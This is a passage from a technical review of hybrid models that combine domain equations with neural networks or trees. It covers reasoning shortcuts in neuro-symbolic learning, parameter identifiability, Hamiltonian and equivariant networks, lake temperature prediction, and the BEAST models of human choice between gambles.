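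These requirements work because they define β as the machine's efficiency at very low effort. The same kind of knowledge determines θ in the cubic example. If g must have zero slope at the origin, then θ must equal the slope of the true curve there, which is 2. This works only if the knowledge is correct and there are enough data near the origin to estimate a slope.

Some parameters have no true value until somebody defines one. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has a parameter for the rate of exponential cooling, but the real cooling isn't exponential, so he had to define the "true" rate from the shape of the curve at one point.

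A neural network in a hybrid also has a prior, since its architecture and regularisation make some corrections easier to learn than others. But engineers usually choose these settings to improve prediction, and seldom to describe how the domain model is likely to fail. The smallest-correction rule is also a prior, because using it amounts to assuming that whatever the domain model lacks is uncorrelated with what it contains.

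### Reading bits from their XOR

Hybrids that use logical rules have the same problem with discrete variables. Suppose each of two images shows a 0 or a 1. A network predicts each bit from its image, and a written rule computes the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The training data contain the images and the correct XOR, but no labels for the individual bits.

If one shared network reads both images, it can label images of 0 and 1 in four ways: correctly, swapped, all as 0, or all as 1. The last two always give an XOR of 0, so training rules them out. The correct and swapped labelings both fit, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. The system can therefore get every XOR right while reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

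With three images, the XOR is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Swapping 0 and 1 now flips all three bits, which changes whether that number is odd. The label is then wrong every time, so only the correct reading is left.

That holds only if the three images share a network. If each image has its own network, each network can be correct or swap 0 and 1, and two swaps cancel out. Four combinations therefore fit the data, one with all three networks correct and three with exactly two swapped. A single network that takes in all three images together has even more solutions, because it can output any three bits with the right XOR. Each of the eight possible inputs then has four acceptable outputs.

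| How the images are read | Readings that fit, two bits | Readings that fit, three bits |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network, one image at a time | 2 | 1 |
| A separate network for each image | 2 | 4 |
| One network that takes in all images together | 16 | 65,536 |

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a reading that achieves the best possible score on the training labels but doesn't match the true concepts. They also give a general way to count shortcuts. Let c be the true concepts in an input, α(c) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. A reading α fits if

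β(α(c)) = β(c) for every combination c in the training data

The count includes every α that the network can represent and that passes this test. One of them is the correct reading and the rest are shortcuts. If the network can represent any α and is trained on every combination of concepts, the count is the product of m^m over all labels, where m is the number of combinations that lead to a given label. For three bits, with four combinations per label, this gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. The theorem assumes that every input shows its concepts unambiguously and that the rule gives exactly one label for each combination.

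More examples of combinations already in the training data don't remove any shortcuts, since the condition depends only on which combinations occur. Missing combinations can add shortcuts. In one of Marconato and colleagues' tasks, a shared network reads handwritten digits and the training data contain three sums: 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. These sums fit both the correct reading and one in which 0 is read as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4.

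The count shows whether the labels alone could determine what the latent variable means. It doesn't measure how often training ends in a shortcut, because training may favour some interpretations over others.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on towards pedestrians. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the original car's explanations would be wrong, because they would give a red light as the reason for stopping for a pedestrian. The paper adds that people tend to trust the names in a set of rules because in an ordinary logic program a name means what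 the programmer intended. A network trained on sums of two digits, however, may use the symbols for the left digit to describe the right one and still produce the correct sum.

### Shortcuts as symmetries

A symmetry is a change that leaves something unaltered. For example, flipping both bits does not change the result of XOR, and swapping two digits does not change their sum. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) bases its account on symmetry. It assumes that a network sorts images into groups and examines whether the rules determine the name of each group.

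In one example, four groups, A to D, are each named with a different digit from 0 to 3, under the rules A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. One pair must be 0 and 3, and the other must be 1 and 2. Either pair can have either set of digits, in either order, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 namings satisfy the rules. Neither rule connects the two pairs, so the digits within one pair can be swapped without affecting the other.

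A quick test is therefore to swap two names in the intended answer and check whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that rules with a unique solution always pass this test, but they also show that passing does not guarantee a unique solution. Suppose there are three groups, and each group's number must be one more than the previous group's, with 0 following 2. The intended naming is 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but shifting all three gives 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, and both satisfy every rule.

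A complete check has to search all possible namings. Takemura and colleagues do this with a logic solver, and they prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A check may be quick for many sets of rules, but no known method is quick for all of them. Their main analysis assumes that every group has a different name. Without that assumption, the four-group example has 16 solutions instead of 8. The analysis also takes the groups as given, so it doesn't cover a network that reads all the images together and mixes up whole patterns, as in the last row of the table above.

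Residual coupling has a continuous symmetry of the same kind, since adding any amount c to θ and subtracting cx from g leaves y unchanged. The parameter-coupled river model has one too, since a fuller store with a larger k gives the same flow. Even when rain and evaporation are known, the data can fix only the daily changes in storage, not its level, because adding 100 mm to the store on every day of the record leaves those changes, and therefore the water balance, the same.

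### What removes the ambiguity

The most direct remedy is to measure or label some values of the latent variable. In the river model, one reliable measurement of storage on one day would fix the level for the whole record. In the four-group example, two well-chosen labels are enough. If A is labeled 0, D must be 3, and only the order of B and C remains unknown. Labeling B then settles that order, whereas labeling D would add no information.

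The number of labels a system needs depends heavily on its network architecture. If each of three images has its own network, labelling the bits in a single example rules out every swap. If one unrestricted network processes all three images together, labelling one of the eight combinations only reduces the number of possible readings from 65,536 to 16,384, and a unique reading requires labels for all eight.

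Another remedy is to train the same concepts on several tasks, since a reading must then satisfy all the rules. If the three pairs of digits are labelled with products instead of sums (0 × 1 = 0, 0 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 3 = 3), the labels alone still don't determine the digits. The network could swap 1 and 3, and it could read 2 as anything, because 2 appears only in a multiplication by 0. Sums and products together leave only the correct reading. For two-bit XOR, adding the task of predicting whether both bits are 1 would rule out the swap.

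Restricting the network reduces the number of readings it can represent. Sharing one network across three images cuts the count from 65,536 to one, though in the digit sums a shared network still had two readings. A weaker restriction requires that the original input can be reconstructed from the reported concepts, which prevents the network from reporting the same concepts for two different combinations. For three bits, this still leaves 576 of the 65,536 readings.

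In the river model, the equivalent restriction is to keep k constant. In a dry spell with little evaporation, the flow falls by a fraction 1/k each day, so the record determines k, and k multiplied by the flow gives the storage. The extra 100 mm is no longer possible, because it would require a k that changes from day to day. But if the real catchment drains faster when it is full, a constant k will still give a unique value for the storage, and that value will be wrong.

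All of these remedies have drawbacks. Concept labels are expensive, a second task with the same concepts may not exist, and a restriction must be justified by domain knowledge. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues lists finding remedies that need little labelling as an open problem.

### Fixing the domain model before training the network

Two-stage training protects the meaning of the latent variables in a different way, by fixing θ before the network is trained. Retraining the network from another random start or with a larger architecture doesn't change θ, so the latent variables keep their meaning. With feature coupling, for example, the storage S is always calculated the same way from the weather record, however the network uses it.

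How well fixing a parameter preserves its meaning depends on where the fixed value came from. In the cubic example, fitting the straight line to the data first gives θ = 2.6, the same value that minimizing the correction gives, and the network then learns x³ − 0.6x. If θ = 2 came from a separate laboratory experiment, fixing it would preserve the right value, and the network would learn x³. The final error is zero in both cases, so the second stage of training cannot distinguish them.

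Holding the domain model fixed also doesn't correct errors in its structure. A network added to the Ardèche storage model might learn to predict summer flows well despite the rough evaporation formula, but the value of S that a user sees would be as wrong as before. Similarly, if engineers train a rule-based system's concept reader on labelled examples and then freeze it, the frozen concepts keep any mistakes in the labels.

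## Simulated systems where the true mechanism is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the friction coefficient and can easily check whether a hybrid model recovers it, which nobody can do with real data. The researcher can also remove one built-in assumption, keeping everything else the same, to see whether that assumption causes a gain. Simulations also let the researcher test a model under conditions far from those in the training data.

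Simulations can't show how real domain models fail. If a researcher simulates a pendulum with friction and then deletes friction from the domain model, the model is still exactly right about everything else, whereas a real model's errors are seldom confined to one missing term.

### Joint training and the true parameter

Joint training needs a rule for choosing among the many values of the domain model's parameter θ that fit equally well. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, proposes preferring fits that don't depend on finely tuned network weights. The idea is that a network can make up for a badly wrong θ only with very particular weights, and small changes to them spoil the fit. If θ is right, the network has less to correct, so small changes to its weights do little harm to the fit.

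Each training step first finds the small change to the network's weights, of fixed length ρ, that would raise the error most. It makes this change and calculates which adjustments to θ and the weights would reduce the error from there, then returns to the original weights and applies those adjustments. The error-raising change never includes θ, because if the error stayed flat as θ changed, the data couldn't determine θ.

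Takeishi tested the method on four simulated systems and on measurements from two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. The table compares the method with plain joint training and with a penalty on the size of the network's contribution. For additive models, this penalty is close to Yin and colleagues' smallest-correction rule. The values are averages over five runs, and prediction errors can be compared only within a row.

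| System | Parameter error, plain | Parameter error, size penalty | Parameter error, sharpness-aware | Prediction error, plain | Prediction error, size penalty | Prediction error, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angles | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 | 0.091 | 0.431 | 0.082 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.00093 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 0.308 | 0.187 | 0.013 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
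| Pendulum, images | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.058 | 9.07 | 8.98 | 9.75 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.696 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 51.1 |

Prediction error did not reliably indicate parameter error. For the oscillator, all three methods predicted about equally well, but their errors in estimating a parameter with a true value of 1 ranged from 0.013 to 0.308. For the pendulum angles, the size penalty gave by far the most accurate parameter estimate but by far the worst predictions. In the wind tunnel, θ is a ratio between 0 and 1 with a reference value of 0.7. Plain training gave an error of 0.696, so the fitted ratio must have been close to zero, yet its predictions were only 4% worse than those of the sharpness-aware method.

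The oscillator resembles the cubic example of the previous section. Its domain model includes a spring force proportional to displacement but omits a cubic force that acts in the opposite direction, so the correction is smallest when the spring constant is too low. Takeishi suggests that the size penalty did badly on the harder systems because their two parts are not simply added together. The oscillator's two parts are added together, so the overlap between the two forces seems a likelier explanation there.

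An ordinary penalty on large network weights, which uses no domain knowledge, gave the best parameters for reaction and diffusion, but in the wind tunnel it was no better than plain training.

Takeishi chose each method's settings by the lowest parameter error, which requires knowing the true value. The comparison is fair because every method had this advantage, but the table shows the best result for each method, not what a user who doesn't know the true value would get. This is probably less of a problem for sharpness-aware training, because its parameter error changed little over the usual range of ρ.

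In a harder version of the test, each simulated run had its own parameter, and another network had to infer it from the start of the run. For the oscillator, the inferred values followed the true ones more closely with sharpness-aware training, though with considerable scatter. For the reaction-diffusion system, sharpness-aware training made almost no difference. Takeishi acknowledges that the method has no general guarantee of finding the correct value.

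### Recovering the terms of an equation

Richter and Kilbertus's method, OrthoReg, has to find both which library terms belong in the equation and their coefficients. It penalises overlap between the network's output and the library terms. To calculate this penalty, it multiplies the output by each term, averages each product over the training examples, sums the squared averages and multiplies the sum by a weight. Each training step adjusts the coefficients and the network together to reduce the sum of this penalty, the penalty on the coefficients and the error in the predicted rates of change.

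The main test was a damped pendulum with three extra forces that the library did not contain. The table gives squared errors relative to a hybrid that penalises only the size of the network's output. The F1 score is 1 if the method selects exactly the right terms, and falls if it misses true terms or includes false ones.

| Method | F1 score | Error in training conditions | Error in stress test |
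|---|---|---|---|
| Library terms alone | 0.43 | 0.90 | 4.3 |
| Hybrid with size penalty | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| OrthoReg | 0.93 | 1.34 | 0.003 |
| Two neural baselines | none | 1.12 to 1.14 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

These are errors in the rates of change. When Richter and Kilbertus ran the models forward to predict the pendulum's position and speed in training conditions, OrthoReg's error was about twelve times that of the hybrid with the size penalty. Outside those conditions, OrthoReg's equation was much better. The hybrid with the size penalty was about eight times worse than the neural baselines in the stress test, so including equations in a model does not by itself make it extrapolate well.

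An F1 score measures whether a method selects the right terms, not how accurately it estimates their coefficients. One of the missing forces was 0.15 × tanh(speed), which at low speeds acts almost exactly like a 0.15 reduction in the friction coefficient. A method that keeps the network uncorrelated with the library will attribute most of that force to friction, so it can select the friction term correctly but get its coefficient wrong.

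Richter and Kilbertus chose their settings by prediction error on held-out runs from the training conditions, so a user who doesn't know the true equation could follow the same procedure. Results on other systems were weaker. For an oscillator with two resting positions, they trained only on motion around one position and tested on the other side. OrthoReg's average error was 4.9, against 7.5 for the size penalty, but the size penalty's error varied by 6.2 between runs, so the gain was mostly in reliability.

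### Learning the parameters before the corrections

Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, avoid the competition between θ and the network by fixing θ first. They simulate many runs of the domain model with known parameters and train an encoder network to infer the parameters from a run. They then freeze the encoder, apply it to the observed data, and train correction networks on the domain model's errors. One set of corrections applies at all times, while another is multiplied by the intervention, such as a push or a drug dose, and so has no effect without one.

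In one experiment, the observed system was a heavy cylinder swinging from one end, but the domain model described a point mass on a weightless rod. The training data consisted of 5,000 runs with a constant turning force between 10 and 12 units. On new runs with similar forces, the hybrid was slightly better than a pure learner. With forces of 12.5 to 13.5, both models' errors rose, but the hybrid's rose less. The domain model alone did worst in both cases.

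Meir and colleagues attribute the domain model's poor results to incomplete physics, but its equation has the same form as the cylinder's:

angular acceleration = −A × sin(angle) + B × turning force

For a point mass m on a rod of length l, A is g/l and B is 1/(ml²), so a point mass with the right l and m reproduces any cylinder exactly. For a cylinder 4.25 m long with a radius of 2.25 m and a mass of 3.75 kg, the right length is 3.43 m and the right mass is 2.32 kg. The domain model is therefore not misspecified in the strict sense, and its errors came from the values the encoder inferred. This makes the test easier than it looks. The example also shows that a parameter can give perfect predictions without being faithful, since the cylinder's actual mass is 3.75 kg. Meir and colleagues warn that their inferred parameters are "effective" ones, not estimates of the true values.

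The other experiment concerned propofol, an anaesthetic. The domain model was a set of equations from 1998 for how the drug moves between blood, muscle and fat, based on data from 24 healthy adults. A later model, based on about 1,000 people, served as the true mechanism. The patients' ages, weights and other characteristics came from 12,155 real hospital records, but the drug concentrations were simulated. Each method had to choose the dose that would produce a target concentration at the site in the brain where the drug acts. Here the equations took their parameters from the patient's characteristics, so there was no encoder.

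The training data covered only patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index of 30 or less. For similar patients, the pure learner chose the best doses. The hybrid did best for patients who were older, heavier or both. For patients who were both older and heavier, the pure learner did worse than the 1998 equations alone.

These results support using equations for extrapolation, with some reservations. The domain model was based on 24 adults aged 26 to 81, so the hybrid had indirect evidence about people over 60 that the pure learner lacked. The pure learner also tracked only two drug concentrations, while the hybrid tracked the drug stored in muscle and fat. Because Meir and colleagues did not compare their hybrid with a jointly trained one, the experiments don't show how much fixing the parameters first contributed to the results.

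### What made Hamiltonian networks work

A domain model usually contains several assumptions, and a hybrid that beats a pure learner may owe its success to only one of them. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, examined a well-known case. A Hamiltonian network learns a formula for the energy of a mechanical system, and Hamilton's equations turn that energy into motion:

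rate of change of position = ∂H/∂p

rate of change of momentum = −∂H/∂q

Here H is the energy, q the position and p the momentum. Such networks predicted simulated pendulums much better than a neural ODE, which is a plain network that outputs the rates of change directly. The usual explanation was that they conserve energy.

Gruver and colleagues tested models on chains of pendulums and weights on springs, over periods 20 times as long as those in training. They found that a Hamiltonian network and a neural ODE with the same prediction error violated conservation of the true energy by about the same amount. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy given by its learned formula. That formula can differ substantially from the true one even if its slopes, which determine the motion, are nearly right.

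Penalising a neural ODE for departing from Hamiltonian structure improved its long-range predictions only negligibly, even at the best penalty weight.

Having the network learn only the acceleration is much simpler, and it did help. Velocity is by definition the rate of change of position, so a network that receives velocity as an input doesn't need to learn that part. For a system with n coordinates, this leaves n functions to learn instead of 2n. A neural ODE with this one change performed nearly as well as the Hamiltonian network on many systems.

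The remaining gap was in systems described by angles. For a chain of pendulums, the acceleration formula has many more terms than the energy formula, so the energy is easier to learn. For weights on springs in ordinary x and y coordinates, the two formulas are about equally complicated, and the Hamiltonian network had no advantage. A plain neural ODE was an exception to this pattern, beating both alternatives on two of three additional systems.

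The choice of coordinates helps by simplifying the function the network has to learn, and an engineer could get some of that benefit without Hamilton's equations. Someone who compared a Hamiltonian network with a plain neural ODE would attribute all of that benefit to the physics.

### Built-in symmetry against rotated examples

Symmetry is another kind of domain knowledge. Rotating a scene of colliding blocks by 30 degrees rotates the correct prediction by 30 degrees too. An equivariant network is built so that its predictions rotate with the scene. An easier alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of its examples.

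Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an equivariant network with an ordinary one on simulated collisions between 3 to 10 rigid objects. They held computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples over five orders of magnitude, which produced the learning curves needed to assess data efficiency. The equivariant network was more accurate throughout, and the gap widened substantially as examples became scarce. But with augmentation and thousands of passes through the data, the ordinary network became as data-efficient as the equivariant one.

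The gain in data efficiency was therefore real, but it did not require a special architecture. In a study without augmentation, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the architecture. The ordinary network also had domain knowledge built in, because both networks had to move each object as a rigid body. This restriction had substantially improved accuracy in early trials.

The equivariant network kept its computational advantage even with data augmentation. With practically unlimited data, its error was about half the ordinary network's at every computing budget. However, Brehmer and colleagues measured computation in theoretical operations, and their equivariant software used the hardware less efficiently, so the saving in actual training time may be smaller.

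Built-in symmetry mattered more in a later study, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), which trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. As data, network size and computation grew, the error of equivariant networks, which have the symmetry built in, fell faster than that of ordinary networks, so their proportional advantage increased with scale. Training an ordinary network with an added penalty for errors on rotated molecules did not give the same benefit.

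The two studies' findings on augmentation are compatible. Brehmer and colleagues found that augmentation closed the gap when a network trained on a small data set thousands of times, but made no difference when it trained on each example once, as in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's main experiments. The networks Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared also differed in more than symmetry, though they found a similar trend within one architecture when they let it represent directions in finer detail.

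*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) nevertheless describes a recent trend from strict equivariance towards augmentation where data are plentiful, because augmentation performs similarly, is simpler and needs less computation. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model that dropped AlphaFold 2's built-in symmetry. For forces between atoms, *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) reports that equivariant models typically need fewer examples. It adds that most studies of this vary the number of training structures without examining how researchers selected them or whether the result depends on the test set.

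### How nearly right the equations must be

Richter and Kilbertus varied the size of the forces missing from their pendulum library. When these forces were small, the methods differed little on the easier tests. When they were large, with coefficients of 2 instead of 0.3 or less, every method did badly and OrthoReg kept only a modest lead. OrthoReg's advantage was greatest between these extremes, and it shrank when the missing forces closely resembled terms in the library. Meir and colleagues similarly suggest, from building their own models, that a pure learner may do better when the equations are very poor and that corrections may only add noise when the equations are nearly complete.

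Gruver and colleagues then tested the models on simulated robots, which gain energy from motors and lose it when they touch the ground. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on all of them, because the assumption of conserved energy made even the training data hard to fit. The neural ODE that learned only acceleration did much better than both. Its built-in relation between position and velocity holds for a walking robot as well as for a frictionless pendulum, so including it did not hurt performance when the rest of the physics changed.

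Recovering a true parameter therefore has the strictest requirements for the domain model. Its equations must correctly describe their part of the system and be unable to reproduce the effects of the part they leave out. Wrong equations can still improve extrapolation, as the 1998 propofol equations did for dosing in older and heavier patients. Gains from very general assumptions, such as symmetry or the definition of velocity, don't depend on the detailed equations.

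There is less evidence on data efficiency. Takeishi, Richter and Kilbertus, and Meir and colleagues compared their methods mainly on one dataset size per system, so their results concern parameters and extrapolation rather than how many examples a hybrid saves.

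## Real data: lakes with few measurements and people choosing between gambles

Lake Mendota in Wisconsin has far more temperature records than most lakes, so researchers can measure a learning curve there by discarding most of the records. Xiaowei Jia and colleagues did this in *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, using a network that combines simulation pretraining with penalty coupling. Small samples matter in practice because fewer than 5% of the lakes that the US Geological Survey studies have ten or more days of temperature observations.

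### A lake with sixteen measurements

The domain model was the General Lake Model, which simulates how sunlight warms the water, how its layers mix, and how evaporation and outgoing radiation cool it. Modellers normally calibrate parameters such as water clarity to each lake, but Jia and colleagues left them at their default values. Without calibration, the model's typical error against temperatures measured in Lake Mendota was 2.95 °C.

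They ran it for every day from April 1980 to December 2014 and trained an LSTM to reproduce the simulated temperatures from the weather and the depth. Then they trained the LSTM further on real measurements. The training objective also penalized predictions in which the lake's heat content changed by more or less than the heat entering and leaving it would allow.

The full training set had 8,037 measurements, and the test set had 5,121 from 1991 to 2003. The team made smaller training sets by dropping measurements at random, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives average errors in °C.

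| Training measurements | Lake model, calibrated on them | Network alone | Network with energy penalty | Network with penalty and pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | – | – | 2.46 |
| 16 (0.2%) | 2.62 | 4.62 | 4.11 | 2.06 |
| 161 (2%) | 2.42 | 2.31 | 2.15 | 1.59 |
| 1,607 (20%) | 2.32 | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| 8,037 (100%) | 1.84 | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.38 |

The last two columns compare the same network with and without pretraining. The pretrained network was slightly more accurate with 16 measurements than the other was with 161, so it needed about a tenth as many. With 1,607, it was more accurate than the other was with all 8,037. The difference in error shrank from about 2 °C with 16 measurements to 0.09 °C with the full set, as learning theory predicts. The energy penalty reduced the error much less than pretraining did. With 2% of the data, the penalty lowered it from 2.31 to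 2.15 °C, and adding pretraining lowered it to 1.59 °C.

This is evidence of data efficiency, but the tenfold figure is probably too high. The LSTM has roughly 2,500 weights, and when trained on 16 measurements without pretraining, it did much worse than the uncalibrated simulator, which used no measurements. Jia and colleagues give one network size for all the experiments. A smooth seasonal curve for each depth, with only a few coefficients, might be a fairer baseline for 16 measurements, but their learning curves don't include one.

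The small training sets were also unusually informative. Sixteen measurements picked at random from more than twenty years will cover several seasons and depths, whereas a poorly monitored lake's measurements may all come from one summer. The pretraining simulations covered the test years too, using the actual weather from those years. This didn't reveal any measured lake temperatures, and it is reasonable when reconstructing a lake's past, but a forecaster wouldn't have the actual weather for future years.

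Pretraining reduced the number of measurements needed even when the simulated lake had a very different shape, water clarity or climate from Mendota. Much of what the network gained may therefore have been general knowledge about lakes, such as the way the surface warms in summer while deep water stays cold.

The pretrained network's advantage in accuracy came from deeper water, while the calibrated lake model was more accurate in the top 6 metres. Even with the energy penalty, the network's heat budget balanced less well than the lake model's. The network is also not especially transparent, because a user can't look up how much mixing or evaporation produced a predicted temperature.

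Evidence from chemical plants is harder to interpret. *Hybrid Methods Improve Key Variable Prediction in Process Industry* (2026), a press release from Frontiers Journals, describes tests of feature coupling and penalty coupling on a distillation column and a methane reformer. With 100 to 400 samples and 10 to 20% noise, the hybrids improved R² (the share of variation explained) by up to 5.2% for random forests, 17.7% for boosted trees and 36.2% for neural networks.

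The samples came from simulations with added noise, so the domain model was probably much more accurate than it would be in a working plant. The large differences between learners also suggest that part of the gain arose because neural networks perform poorly with a few hundred samples.

### How BEAST predicts a choice

Research on human choice offers real data, contests with hidden test problems, and a theory accurate enough to compete without machine learning. Suppose people can choose between option A, which pays 5 shekels for certain, and option B, which has a 10% chance of paying 60 shekels and otherwise pays nothing. The task is to predict what fraction will choose each option.

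BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, is a domain model published by the psychologist Ido Erev and colleagues in 2017. It simulates thousands of imaginary people. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, each of them chooses A if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of an option's expected value, which is the true expected value when the probabilities are known. ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, and e is random noise. The imagined outcomes come from four "sampling tools":

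- An unbiased draw uses the real probabilities.
- A uniform draw treats all the possible outcomes as equally likely.
- A sign draw considers only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss.
- A pessimistic draw favours the worst outcome.

In the example, the expected values are 5 and 6, so the first bracket is −1, which slightly favours B. If a person imagines one unbiased outcome, there is a 90% chance that B pays nothing in it. In that case the second bracket is 5 − 0 = 5, the total is 4, and without noise the person chooses A. So most people of this type choose A even though B is worth more on average. With a uniform draw, B pays 60 in half of the imagined outcomes, so the person chooses B half the time.

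The imaginary people differ in their noise, in how many outcomes they imagine and in how they lean between options. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) gives the calibrated limits, which include a noise standard deviation of up to 7 and up to three imagined outcomes. For someone with a standard deviation of 3.5, noise would reverse one option's lead of 4 over another about 13% of the time. BEAST's prediction is the fraction of imaginary people who choose each option.

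### Turning a theory into features

Psychological Forest, a hybrid from 2017, uses feature coupling to give BEAST's contents to a random forest, which averages many decision trees:

predicted choice rate = N(x, m, BEAST's prediction)

Here N is the forest, x describes the two gambles, and m is a set of quantities based on BEAST's mechanisms. One is the probability that B pays more than A minus the probability that A pays more than B, which in the example is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Another is the difference between the options' averages if all outcomes were equally likely, which is 30 − 5 = 25. The first quantity favors A and the second favors B, and the forest has to learn from data how much each one matters.

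Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, call the mechanism quantities "insights" and the theory's numerical prediction a "foresight". BEAST stays fixed while the trees are trained, and the trees produce the final prediction.

### Two contests

In a 2015 contest to predict choices between gambles, the organisers' baseline, BEAST, beat every machine learning method that used no theory. The winning entry was a slightly modified BEAST with no machine learning, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019).

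*Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) describes a hybrid entry that reproduced all 14 known anomalies in human choice that the contest covered. It ranked above every entry that was not a variant of BEAST but below BEAST itself, so adding a learner to some theory was not enough to win.

The next contest, CPC18, had 210 choice problems for training and 60 for testing. The test problems stayed secret until the deadline. People faced each problem 25 times, with feedback from the sixth choice on, and entrants predicted the choice rate in each block of five choices. Some gambles had up to ten outcomes, and some had unknown probabilities.

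Entrants submitted 20 models. The winner, later called BEAST-GB, used Psychological Forest's features as inputs to gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

The organisers converted each model's squared error into an equivalent number of observations. This is the number of people whose choices a researcher would have to average to predict the next person's choice better than the model does. It is the same kind of figure as in the earlier example, where a rough guess about a stream was worth 16 measurements. It measures a model's accuracy, not how many training problems the model needs.

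| Entry | Rank | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST-GB, a hybrid | 1 | 23.7 |
| Modified BEAST, no machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only entry that used no behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

Plonsky and colleagues checked these differences by resampling the 60 test problems 10,000 times. The theory-only entry that came second beat the winning hybrid in 39.5% of the resamples, so it could easily have won. The theory-free entry was significantly worse than the hybrid. Theory-only models also took third to fifth place. The contest therefore gives strong evidence that theory helped, but little evidence that a learned component improved on the best theory.

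The choice of learning algorithm also mattered a good deal. The organisers ran Psychological Forest, which uses a random forest, with default settings as a second baseline, and its squared error was 0.00681. The winner used the same features with boosted trees instead, which reduced the error to 0.00569 in its submitted predictions. That reduction is more than five times the gap between the winner and the theory-only runner-up. With the random forest, the hybrid would have lost to five theory-only entries.

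All seven hybrids in the contest used BEAST or a close variant as a feature. This is some evidence in BEAST's favour, but the organisers had also published working code for it, which made it the easiest theory to use.

### How much of the gain came from psychology

Much of the improvement over raw data came from basic features computed with simple arithmetic. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews a 2017 test of basic and psychological features, apparently the one for Psychological Forest. The basic features reduced squared error by more than 70%, and the psychological features reduced the remaining error by 37%, leaving less than 19% of the original error.

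The basic features in Psychological Forest are the differences between the two options in expected value, standard deviation, lowest payoff and highest payoff. Suggesting these features requires no theory of human choice.

Decision trees particularly need such help because they split the data on one input at a time. They can only approximate the product of a payoff and a probability, and they need many examples to do so. When a hybrid outperforms trees trained on raw payoffs and probabilities, the gain could therefore come from multiplication alone rather than from the theory. Gruver and colleagues found something similar in simulated mechanics, where the choice of coordinates accounted for much of the apparent benefit of Hamilton's equations.

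After the contest, Plonsky and colleagues removed features from both the forest and the boosted trees. Both models predicted worse without BEAST's prediction. The models also predicted worse with BEAST's prediction and the description of the gambles but without the insights. The drop in accuracy was sometimes large. However, the team kept the settings chosen for the full set of features, so retuning might have improved the reduced models.

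BEAST's prediction helps the trees, which is a little surprising because they already have the components it is built from. But 210 training problems may be too few for the trees to learn how to combine those components. BEAST combines them in a way that people worked out from earlier experiments.

### BEAST against prospect theory

Prospect theory, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is the best-known theory of risky choice. In it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and distort probabilities. Its later, cumulative version applies the distortion to the chance of getting an outcome at least as good, or at least as bad, as a given one.

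Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with this version and two other theories, the priority heuristic and decision by sampling. They used only problems with known probabilities and choices made before any feedback, the conditions classical theories address. That left 182 training problems and 48 test problems. They tested each theory alone and then as a feature in a random forest that also received the description of the gambles.

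| Theory | Squared error alone | Squared error as a feature | Equivalent observations as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 | 16.75 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, with random choice | 0.0198 | 0.0190 | 7.57 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, without random choice | 0.1406 | 0.0232 | 6.13 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 | 4.51 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 | 3.72 |

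Adding the forest improved every theory, but it reduced BEAST's error by only 8%. The two versions of prospect theory illustrate which errors the forest can correct. The version without random choice predicts that everyone picks the same option, so it predicts choice rates very badly. The forest can change a prediction that everyone picks B to, for example, a prediction that about 70% do, which removes most of the error. It can't so easily correct a theory that ranks the problems badly.

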